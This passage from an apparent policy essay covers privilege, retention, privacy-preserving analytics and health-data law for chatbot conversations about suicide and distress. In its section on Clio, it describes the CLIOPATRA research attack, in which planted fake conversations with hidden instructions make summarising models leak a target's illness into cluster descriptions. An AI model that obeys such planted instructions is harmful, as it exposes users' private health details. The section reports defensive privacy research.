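Robbins finds none of them in chatbot conversations. A company can change its terms of service, and no licensing board can discipline the model. A single conversation might also mix a recipe, a tax question and a confession of despair. On the public benefit, Robbins points out that people already tell chatbots sensitive things without privilege. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar objection in his *Jaffee* dissent, asking how therapy had thrived before the privilege existed.

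Robbins's last point depends on whether fear of exposure silences people, and the evidence on that needs separate treatment. His point about duties is stronger, but it partly describes current law, which a legislature could change by imposing a duty of confidentiality on chatbot companies. Robbins favours such a duty but does not think it should keep relevant evidence out of court, since judges can already redact records, review them in private and restrict who sees them.

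The difference in business models is harder to resolve. A therapist takes notes to treat the patient, whereas a chatbot company may want transcripts to train its next model or sell advertising. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre, argues that hiding chats from courts is hard to justify while the company remains free to examine them for commercial purposes. A credible privilege might therefore require that the company be unable to read protected conversations or be legally barred from doing so.

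This condition is hard for OpenAI to meet because it wants to monitor the same conversations for danger. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would make messages inaccessible even to its own staff, along with automated detection of safety issues. It said it might still pass critical risks to a small team of reviewers. Such a system would keep staff from routinely reading most users' messages, but reviewers would need some way to see the cases the software sent them, and a court could ask for those cases.

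Some lawyers would rather discourage people from confessing to chatbots than protect what they confess. Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), a reply to Gilman on a legal blog, proposes that chatbots warn users that courts can use their words against them. The blogger accepts that the warning would stop some people from talking, but thinks this would be no great loss given how bad chatbot advice can be. That view is reasonable when someone is asking how to defend an arson charge, but much harder to accept when someone has told nobody else that they want to die, unless the warning also leads them to a person who can help.

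### Who would hold an AI privilege

The most common objection to an AI privilege is that it would mainly protect AI companies. In Mashable's *Health chatbots could pave the way for ‘AI privilege’ in court* (2026), the privacy lawyer Lily Li says, "We don't want a situation where there's just a pure liability shield." The same article suggests that Altman's remarks may have been a response to demands for chat logs in OpenAI's own lawsuits. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the objection's strength depends on who could invoke the privilege.

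The International Center for Law and Economics assumes that the privilege would belong to the user, as it does in therapy. A living user who wanted to sue OpenAI could then waive it and put the transcript before a jury without the company's consent. If OpenAI held the privilege instead, it could refuse to give Adam Raine's parents the messages they say contributed to his death, which would be a decisive objection to granting it.

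Roth and Wexler note that the attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, and an AI privilege might do the same. A statute would then need to name someone who could waive it for a dead user, most obviously the estate's representative. With such a rule, Adam's parents could still bring their case. If the statute also included a patient-litigant exception, they could not use his transcript selectively, because OpenAI would be entitled to other parts that bore on his state of mind.

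A user-held privilege would be much worse for people whom a user had harmed. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims want to know what the shooter told ChatGPT, but she or her estate would hold the privilege, leaving the families in the same position as Ricky Allen's family in 1996. Scalia warned in his dissent that the therapy privilege would cause "occasional injustice" to individuals who could not prove a valid claim. Gilman's exception for crime would help in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but only if it covered relevant conversations in which the user did not openly plan the crime.

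A privilege would make investigations harder for state attorneys general, who need conversations from many users and cannot ask each one for a waiver. The International Center for Law and Economics leaves open whether a company should merely preserve privileged records or be able to assert the privilege on the user's behalf. Letting companies assert it would bring back much of the liability shield, because OpenAI could refuse to give a regulator thousands of conversations in the name of users who had never objected to sharing them.

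A statute could protect users without letting companies use the privilege to shield themselves from investigation. It would allow a company to invoke the privilege only when someone wants to use a conversation against the user. Regulators investigating the company could still see conversations under a judge's supervision, with names removed. This privilege would be narrower than the one Altman has asked for and more complicated than the therapy privilege.

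### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Early deletion and legal privilege both leave open whether a company may use crisis conversations to improve its service while it has them. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, faced that question years before ChatGPT existed.

The researcher danah boyd (2022), a founding member of Crisis Text Line's board, describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* how the charity's uses of its data grew. The service had to store messages so that one counsellor could take over from another. Supervisors reviewed conversations to give counsellors feedback, and the charity then used what it learned to train new volunteers. Software analysed incoming texts to move people in the greatest physical danger to the front of the queue. Outside researchers later got controlled access to data from which the charity had removed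 identifying details.

Texters did not explicitly consent to any of these uses. They received a link to the terms of service, which boyd knew nobody in crisis would read. She still concluded that not learning from the conversations would be unethical, because better-trained counsellors could help the next person. This is probably the best argument for letting chatbot companies learn from conversations too.

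The board then allowed the charity's founder to start Loris.ai, a for-profit company, to sell businesses training based on what the charity had learned about handling difficult conversations. The charity kept a significant share in Loris and gave it access to scrubbed conversation data under an agreement modelled on the one for researchers. The board had refused outright to sell data. According to boyd, some members thought Loris might help fund the crisis service, while she hoped its training would reduce the need for such a service.

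The arrangement drew fierce criticism after Politico reported on it on 28 January 2022. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2022), which had earlier supported the charity's work on sharing data with academics, said that commercial use violated the intimate nature of the conversations, however thoroughly identifying details had been removed. It noted that the charity had promised on its website in 2016 never to allow commercial use. Wired's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* imagined a texter being told plainly that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool, and asked, "Would you keep texting?"

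Crisis Text Line gave in within days, announcing in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The charity said Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020. It also put a short plain-language summary at the top of its terms. Its chief executive, Dena Trujillo (2025), later wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity had required Loris to return or delete the data and had made no money from the relationship. Neither statement describes any check that Loris had complied. boyd wrote that she would not have voted for Loris if she had known what she knew by 2022.

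The critics objected to the purpose for which the conversations were used, even without an example of a texter being identified. This makes the case awkward for AI companies. A charity could distinguish training its own counsellors from helping a business sell software, but when OpenAI uses a distressed person's conversation to make ChatGPT safer, it also improves a commercial product. EPIC's objection could cover that too, although making replies to suicidal users safer is much closer to what those users came for than customer-service training was. A company could make the distinction more convincing by keeping crisis conversations out of general training and using them only for safety work, with the user's permission.

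Texters can have their data deleted by sending the word DELETE, which replaced an earlier codeword. But the charity at first relied on counsellors to explain this option to those who asked, so texters who didn't think to ask might never have known about it. Automatic deletion protects people who are too distressed to look for a deletion setting.

### When deletion destroys the evidence

The main objection to early deletion is that a harmed user may need the transcript after the company has erased it. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, four months after his death and less than a year after he began using ChatGPT regularly. If OpenAI had deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have held only about the last month of his when he died, and none by the end of May. A 90-day limit would have erased the last messages by the end of July. A one-year limit would have preserved the full history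 until the lawsuit, when a legal hold would have stopped further deletion.

Early deletion also benefits a company that wants to hide embarrassing evidence. The company can say it deleted the logs to protect privacy, and a bereaved family has no way to tell whether that was the real reason.

One reply is that the app could store a copy on the user's phone or computer after the company deletes its own, so that the user or their family could still prove what the chatbot had written. The International Center for Law and Economics points out that courts can still obtain the user's copy. But a lawyer would have to pursue one person instead of asking a company for millions of conversations at once.

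Keeping a copy at home also has risks. A violent partner might find it, the user might delete it in shame, or the company could claim that someone had altered it. To help settle claims of alteration, the company could keep a digital fingerprint of each long conversation. A court could check the user's copy against the fingerprint, but no one could read the conversation from it.

The other reply is to set a short, fixed retention period and give users or relatives a simple way to pause deletion. Adam's parents could have used it once they had searched his devices, but a family that suspects nothing will not ask in time. A company could instead keep conversations flagged as serious for longer and delete the rest. This would save much of the evidence that matters, but the most sensitive conversations would be kept the longest. In the example above, about 88% of the people whose conversations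 the company kept for longer would not have been at risk.

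## The case for measuring failures without reading conversations

Some safety work may not require anyone to read flagged conversations, although the dispute over how long to keep them rests on the assumption that someone will need to. To find out whether its chatbot has become better at answering suicidal users, a company mainly needs to know how often the chatbot fails, and software can count failures without showing anyone a message. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on privacy technology, the OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that strong safeguards do not require routine human access to what people write.

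A company that worked this way could keep its staff from reading most transcripts and still publish its failure rates. OpenAI has not yet committed to publishing its own.

### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into statistics:

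1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another model converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups called clusters.
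3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and staff browse them on a map or a tree.

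An analyst sees a description such as "seeking help with panic attacks at work" and the number of conversations it covers, but not the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a company could afford one every week.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the finished clusters.

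The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, so it is less relevant to safety than it looks. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing it when Claude has to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Claude would have to judge both to determine whether a chatbot failed to offer crisis help to someone who needed it.

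In the same guidance, Anthropic warns that Clio tends to overreport problems. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Clio will report a fault every time. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises researchers not to use cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to find out what each category contains.

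### What automated studies found about emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied Clio to conversations in which people sought advice, counselling, coaching, companionship or romantic or sexual roleplay. Anthropic used a model to pick these out of about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, and found 131,484, or 2.9% of the total.

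Claude pushed back against something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. In counselling conversations, it often did so when people expressed an intention to kill or injure themselves. That is reassuring, but Anthropic did not report how many people expressed such an intention and got neither pushback nor a referral to help, which you would need to know to measure failure.

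Users' messages also tended to become slightly more positive as conversations went on. The instructions in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) told the model rating the messages to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. They gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. Someone who had grown calm after deciding to die would have counted as an improvement. Anthropic cautions that it measured language and not how people felt, but a reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect this problem.

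To check Claude's labels, three people read and labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for example by submitting feedback. They agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time and on whether Claude had pushed back 89.8% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence that Claude labels pushback accurately, because pushback is uncommon. If it occurred in 10% of the sample, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the sample may have contained more pushback than that, but a test of how well a rare failure is detected needs many examples of it.

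For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five looked for broad themes, such as loneliness and vulnerability. The other 20 looked for specific signs, such as seeking support or preferring the chatbot to people, and ran only if a related broad classifier had found something. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without human review, and kept only the labels for the study.

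Phang and colleagues found that most of roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but some users in the top tenth triggered one in more than half of their conversations. They could see this difference and follow changes over time because they had tied each classifier label to an internal user identifier. Anthropic did not analyze individual users, so it could not study emotional dependence on Claude.

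But the linked labels also form a record of how lonely or vulnerable each person seems, so a study can produce sensitive data about users even if no human reads their conversations.

### An attack on Clio and an audit of it

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following instructions to leave out private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to make the models include those details anyway. They ran a local copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added invented medical conversations as targets.

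An attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker writes a fake conversation containing the known details, so that Clio will put it in the same cluster as the person's real conversation. The fake conversation also contains hidden instructions telling Clio's models to reveal the illness in the cluster's description. If Clio requires 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker submits 49 copies, and the person's conversation is the 50th. The attacker then reads the illness in the published description.

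With Claude models running the system, the best version of the attack identified the illness of 39 out of 100 targets, compared with 22 for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found an illness in a matching description, named an illness for 17 targets and was right each time. The attack became much harder in larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 2% of targets, again without a wrong answer.

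These runs left out Clio's final privacy check. Annamalai and colleagues tested automated checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

Anthropic commissioned its own privacy test in 2026, when it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. The team did link one cluster of conversations to a popular open-source software project, so Anthropic promised to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

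The audit assumed an attacker who works only from published data, so it does not rule out attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, because it draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations and reveals the dates only after the study. An attacker would have to plant a great many copies without knowing when to plant them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

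Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to this trouble. But the attack shows that Clio's safeguards are obstacles and not guarantees, and some obstacles may weaken as more outsiders get access. (Kairouz works at Google and helped to design a rival to Clio, which gives him an interest in the question but doesn't change the results.)

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely changes whether or not any one person's data is included. Without this guarantee, even an exact count can expose someone. If a school reports that its chatbot handled four conversations about suicide last week and five this week, and only one new pupil has arrived, classmates may conclude that the new pupil talked to it about suicide.

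The usual remedy is to add random noise to the result before publishing it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting a result in E from one dataset, and the right side limits how much larger that probability can be than the probability from the other dataset. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and is zero in the example below. A "record" can be one conversation or everything from one user, and the second choice protects people much better.

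Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. A smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. When epsilon is 0.1, including your data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit is about 2.7 times when epsilon is 1. When epsilon is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection.

Suppose a company wants to publish a weekly count of conversations in which its chatbot should have offered crisis help but did not. Software marks these failures, and the company counts at most 10 per user, so adding or removing any one person changes the total by no more than 10.

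For an epsilon of 1, the company adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero. The curve's scale is the largest change one person can cause divided by epsilon, here 10 ÷ 1 = 10, so the probability of noise of size z is proportional to e^(−|z|/10). If one person's data changes the true count by 10, the probability of any given published figure changes by a factor of at most e^(10/10) = e, which is the limit for an epsilon of 1.

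The standard deviation of this noise is 10 × √2, or about 14, and 95% of the time the noise is no larger than 30 in either direction:

| True number of failures | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 12,000 | 11,970 to 12,030 |
| 5 | −25 to 35 |

When there are 12,000 failures, the noise added to the published count is negligible. If a new model cut the number to 10,800, anyone could see the improvement. But the noise would hide a count of five, because even with no failures the company would publish a figure of 5 or more about 30% of the time.

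The company could get a more precise total by counting people instead of conversations. Each person would then change the total by at most 1, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.4, and a true count of five people would usually be reported as between 2 and 8. But a user whom the chatbot failed once would count the same as one whom it failed every night. The limit of 10 has a milder form of this problem, since someone with 60 failed conversations counts as 10. The heavy users in Phang and colleagues' study suggest that such people exist.

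Publishing every week also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest rule, the weekly epsilons add up, so a person who appears in all 52 weekly counts has a total epsilon of 52 for the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would need to add noise with a scale of 520 each week, which is a standard deviation of about 735. A fall from 12,000 to 10,800 would then be hard to distinguish from chance if the company compared only two weeks, but an average over several months would still reveal it.

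Mistakes by the classifier would usually matter more than the noise. If it missed a tenth of 12,000 failures, the count would be 1,200 too low, and changing epsilon would not fix that. A consistent error matters less when the company compares two versions of a model, because it affects both counts. But if the new version words its replies differently, the classifier may make different mistakes, and the comparison could be misleading.

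### Urania and what it loses

A weekly count works only for failures the company already knows to look for. Clio's clusters can reveal problems nobody had thought of, and Google researchers have tried to do the same with a formal privacy guarantee.

Their system, Urania, groups conversations roughly as Clio does, but with a differentially private version of the clustering algorithm. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most common keywords alone. The model writing the description never sees a conversation or a summary of one, so an instruction planted in a fake conversation can't reach it directly.

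The price is detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The epsilons here are totals for all of Urania's steps:

| Privacy setting | Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | none | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high" privacy setting, which is five times weaker than the weekly count in the example, loses more than nine-tenths of the topics, leaving about 300 clusters compared with about 3,700 at the weakest private setting. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. Small groups are the most likely to be left out, and conversations about suicide are a small group on any general chatbot.

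Urania also protects individual conversations rather than users, so its guarantee weakens with every conversation a person has. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night gets much less protection than someone who does so once.

Google has nevertheless used the method on the written requests people make when they create or edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes this work, which focuses mainly on popular uses.

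SHIP, a newer Google system (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers much of the lost detail. It starts with the questions an analyst wants to answer and identifies the categories needed to answer them. It finds common categories in the data and uses a model to suggest others that the noise may have hidden. In a test on WildChat with an epsilon of 1, SHIP supported correct answers to 63% of factual questions, compared with 6% for Urania. Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for this kind of question and acknowledge that their test may favour it, so the gap probably overstates its advantage for open-ended exploration.

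Measuring failures without reading conversations is promising when the failure is already known. A company could define a category such as "expressed suicidal intent, got no crisis help" and break down the number of cases by model version or conversation length.

SHIP did badly when Chen and colleagues used it to find the order of topics within each conversation. It recovered short sequences but lost long ones, because each long sequence was too rare to detect above the noise. This matters because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over many messages. A statistic could show that failures are more common in long conversations, but it would be much less likely to show how a particular group of conversations unfolded.

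### Common failures and rare ones

Aggregate analysis works best for common failures. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each cluster, they compared how often the classifiers had flagged conversations with how worrying a model judged those conversations to be. The two measures mostly agreed, but the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and had caught only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained roleplay on sensitive themes. A company could use the same method to look for groups of despairing users whom its self-harm classifier was missing.

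A rare failure, such as a single reply that encourages a suicide, is much harder to find this way. If a new model gave 20 people the same dangerous answer, a rule requiring 50 conversations per cluster would either hide those conversations or mix them with others. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, even when the consequences could be serious.

New kinds of failure pose a related problem, because nobody has written a question about them yet. Clio can find a new failure that affects many people in similar ways, but it will probably miss one that has just begun. The noise in a differentially private system makes early detection even harder.

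Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that this is hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude. Anthropic removed one question from the results of an Oxford group studying how people feel while using Claude because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted the answers.

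Anthropic evidently thinks that some safety work, such as looking for dangerous users, requires someone to read conversations rather than rely on aggregates. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic tells users that its Clio tool gives employees no access to raw conversations, but that describes its use for research. According to Tamkin and colleagues, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules.

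### The software still needs the text

In all of these systems, software has to process what people wrote, even if no person reads it. That text is revealing. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used artificial conversations based on known user profiles and found that the conversations exposed a large share of each profile, whether or not the imagined user was severely distressed. A break-in where software processes the conversations would be as harmful as one at a company where staff also read them.

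Some designs reduce this risk. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that processes conversations in protected hardware, so that outsiders can check that the company sees only differentially private totals. But restricting access to conversations does not limit how long the company keeps them. Phang and colleagues stored no conversation text for their study, yet OpenAI could still keep the originals on its servers, where a court could demand them.

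A company could go further by counting its failures every few days and then deleting the text. It could still track trends, but if missed crisis referrals doubled one week, engineers could not check for anything they had not thought to measure before the text was deleted.

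## What health-data and AI laws require companies to keep, protect or delete

Whether a company may delete a distressing conversation or keep it for years depends partly on which service the person used and where they live. If an American patient tells a hospital's chatbot, "I have stopped my medication and want to die," federal medical-privacy law protects the message. If the patient sends the same message to ChatGPT, that law almost certainly doesn't apply, and no federal statute limits how long OpenAI may keep an adult's message. A wellness app may have to tell its users about a leak, but in most states it can keep what they write. Users in the European Union can usually demand that a company delete their messages.

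Many users think the law protects them more than it does. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants mistakenly believed that the law protected these conversations as it does disclosures to a licensed therapist. The sample was small and probably leaned towards younger people who were comfortable with technology, so the mistake may be at least as common among everyone else. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, found a similar gap between expectations and the law among 18 people who relied on general chatbots for emotional support.

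### HIPAA and the hospital's chatbot

The main American law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Whether it applies depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. HIPAA covers health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their data. It also covers their "business associates", the contractors that handle identifiable health information for them.

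*Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives examples of when an app developer has to follow HIPAA. A developer is a business associate if a provider hires it to counsel and message patients through an app that copies their answers into the medical record. A doctor's recommendation of an app doesn't make its developer a business associate, even if the patient uses the app to send the doctor a report. If a developer offers one version of an app through a health plan and another directly to consumers, it has to follow HIPAA only for the health plan's version, as long as it keeps the two sets of data apart. Two people who type the same words into nearly identical apps could therefore have very different rights.

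In the hospital, the message about stopping medication is protected health information. The hospital and its contractor must secure it, limit who sees it and notify the patient of a breach. They may use it to review and improve the quality of care without asking the patient, though the contractor can do only what its agreement with the hospital allows.

The patient can ask to see the message and to correct errors in the record, but HIPAA gives no right to have it erased. HIPAA doesn't set a retention period for medical records, but state laws usually do, and they often require hospitals to keep them for years. For a hospital's chatbot, existing law therefore mostly settles the argument over early deletion in favour of keeping the conversation.

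HIPAA has stricter rules for psychotherapy notes. HHS defines these as a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling session, stored separately from the rest of the patient's record. With few exceptions, a provider needs the patient's authorisation to disclose them, even to another clinician who is treating the patient. The Military Health System's *Info Paper Psychotherapy Notes* (2021) lists exceptions, including disclosures to coroners and disclosures to avert a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. Patients have no right to read the notes.

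The message in the example would almost certainly not qualify as a psychotherapy note, because software recorded it and the hospital's system copied it into the ordinary record. HHS also excludes medication monitoring and summaries of symptoms from the definition. Even if the patient had told a human therapist about stopping their medication, that information would probably still belong in the main record, which makes clinical sense because the next doctor needs to know. Psychotherapy notes are also a poor model for chatbot transcripts. HHS justifies their extra protection partly by saying that other people rarely need to read them, but a safety team can't investigate a chatbot's reply without reading it.

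### Promises, breaches and the BetterHelp order

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. For a general chatbot, this mostly means the company must keep its promises. If a company promised to delete conversations after 30 days but kept them for a year, the FTC could take action. OpenAI's promise to keep safety summaries "only for a limited time" would be much harder to enforce because it doesn't include a specific limit.

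The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers vendors of "personal health records" that HIPAA doesn't reach. According to the FTC's guide, these are electronic records of identifiable health information that can draw on more than one source and are controlled mainly by or for the individual. A fitness or wellness app that can combine what users type with readings from a wearable tracker probably qualifies, even if some users never connect a tracker. ChatGPT on its own is a doubtful case, but connecting it to a tracker or patient portal would make it look much more like a personal health record.

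If someone acquires unencrypted health information without the user's authorisation, the company must notify each affected person without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach involves 500 people or more, the company must notify the FTC at the same time, and sometimes the media. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

The rule's definition of a breach covers more than hacking. A company also commits a breach if it sends users' health information to an advertising network without their consent. If an employee opens someone's record without authorisation, the rule presumes that the employee acquired the data unless the company shows otherwise.

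This could apply to a wellness app's safety logs. Staff whose job is to review flagged messages probably have authorisation, provided the company obtained users' agreement to the review, but an employee who looks up a neighbour in the self-harm log does not. The company can tell these cases apart only if it records who opened each entry, so it has a reason to keep that record even after it deletes the conversation.

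But the rule doesn't limit how long a company may keep health data. A wellness app could encrypt every conversation, store it indefinitely and still comply.

The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online platform that connects people with human therapists, is the closest it has come to setting a limit for a mental-health service. In March 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp of sharing customers' private health data with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that the company had pressed customers for sensitive information without adequate policies to protect it, according to Willkie's *For the first time, FTC orders company to compensate consumers* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing and called its conduct standard for the industry.

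Under the FTC's final order, BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, stop disclosing health data for advertising and tell the companies that had received the data to delete it. It also had to follow a retention schedule that limits how long it keeps personal and health information. A chatbot company could adopt such a schedule voluntarily. But the order binds only BetterHelp, and the FTC imposed it after customers had lost control of their data.

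The FTC brought that case under its general powers. It has used the breach rule against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and Easy Healthcare, which makes a fertility app. Both had failed to report sharing health data with advertising platforms, as the New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) explains. These cases make it risky for a wellness app to sell or leak what a suicidal user wrote, but they don't establish how long the app may keep a safety incident log.

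### Washington's deletion right and Utah's sharing ban

Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes much further. Its main provisions took effect in March 2024, and it applies to almost any company that does business in the state and collects consumer health data. That data includes information about mental health and anything an algorithm infers about it. If a Washington resident sent the message to ChatGPT or a wellness app, the act would cover both the message and a classifier's self-harm score. The act exempts information that HIPAA already protects, so it mostly wouldn't apply to the hospital's chatbot.

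A company may collect this data only with the person's consent or as needed to provide a service the person has requested. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and must restrict access to staff who need it. If the person asks for deletion, the company generally has 45 days to respond and must pass the request to contractors and others that received the data. Deleting backups can take up to six months longer. Consumers can sue over violations, in addition to any enforcement by the state.

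The act allows companies to use health data to deal with security incidents, fraud, harassment and illegal activity. A company could probably rely on this to keep a record of a user who threatened violence. Suicidal thoughts are not on the list, so a company would have a weaker case for keeping a self-harm log after the user asked for its deletion. The company might argue that safety monitoring is part of the service the user requested, but this argument is hard to defend once the user has asked it to erase everything.

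The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) directly regulates generative chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a licensed therapist. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Many wellness apps would meet this test, though an app that offers only scripted meditations would not. It is debatable whether ChatGPT meets it.

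The supplier may not sell or disclose a user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types, to a third party. Narrow exceptions let it share health information with a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent, or with the user's health plan at the user's request. It may also share what a contractor needs to keep the chatbot working, if the supplier and the contractor both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The supplier may not use what people type to target them with advertising for other products. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

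These rules would stop a chatbot company from doing what the FTC accused BetterHelp of doing. They set no retention or deletion period, so the company could keep the message indefinitely.

The sharing ban may also be too strict. It has no exception for emergencies, or for users who agree in advance that the company may alert a friend. Read literally, it would prevent a mental-health app in Utah from offering something like OpenAI's Trusted Contact, because the alert reveals that the user discussed suicide. The statute also defines scientific research that an ethics board has approved, but never uses the term again, so researchers get no exception. A court might interpret the ban less strictly, but a cautious company could decide it was safer not to alert anyone.

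### Health data under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an American company offers its chatbot to people in the EU. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Health data is any personal data that reveals information about a person's physical or mental health, so a message disclosing distress qualifies whether the user sends it to a hospital, a wellness app or ChatGPT.

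A flag probably counts as health data too, even if it is wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the information revealed is correct. A company that mistakenly marks a novelist as suicidal would therefore hold health data. This makes the millions of false flags in the earlier calculation a legal problem in Europe as well as a privacy problem.

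A company could try to rely on several of the exceptions in Article 9:

- *Explicit consent* is the most obvious choice for a consumer chatbot. The company would have to ask clearly instead of relying on a sentence in its terms of service, and users could withdraw consent at any time.
- *Vital interests* permits uses that protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most people who can type a coherent message could consent, so this exception doesn't justify scanning everyone.
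- *Health care* suits the hospital, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy. It fits a general chatbot company badly.
- *Legal claims* would let a company keep evidence for a lawsuit. It would be difficult to stretch this to every conversation on the theory that someone might sue one day.
- *Substantial public interest* and *scientific research* both require a basis in EU or national law.

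A legislature could write a specific exception for suicide prevention. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 has a similar exception that allows some uses of sensitive data without consent to safeguard people at risk. In an EU country without such a law, a company that logs possible suicidal intent depends mostly on consent, which is an unreliable basis for monitoring people in crisis.

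Article 5 of the GDPR also limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies someone to as long as its purpose requires. The law doesn't specify a number of days, so the company has to justify its own retention period. It might need the full message for a few hours to decide whether to send an alert, and for a few weeks to handle a complaint. Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, so a company could keep its failure rates permanently after deleting the conversations they were calculated from.

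A person who recovers may ask OpenAI to erase everything. Article 17 of the GDPR gives them that right if OpenAI no longer needs the data, or if they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground. OpenAI would normally have a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests. The right covers scores, reviewers' notes and safety summaries, because they are all personal data. To keep any of them, OpenAI would need a specific reason, such as a legal obligation, a legal claim, or research that erasure would seriously impair.

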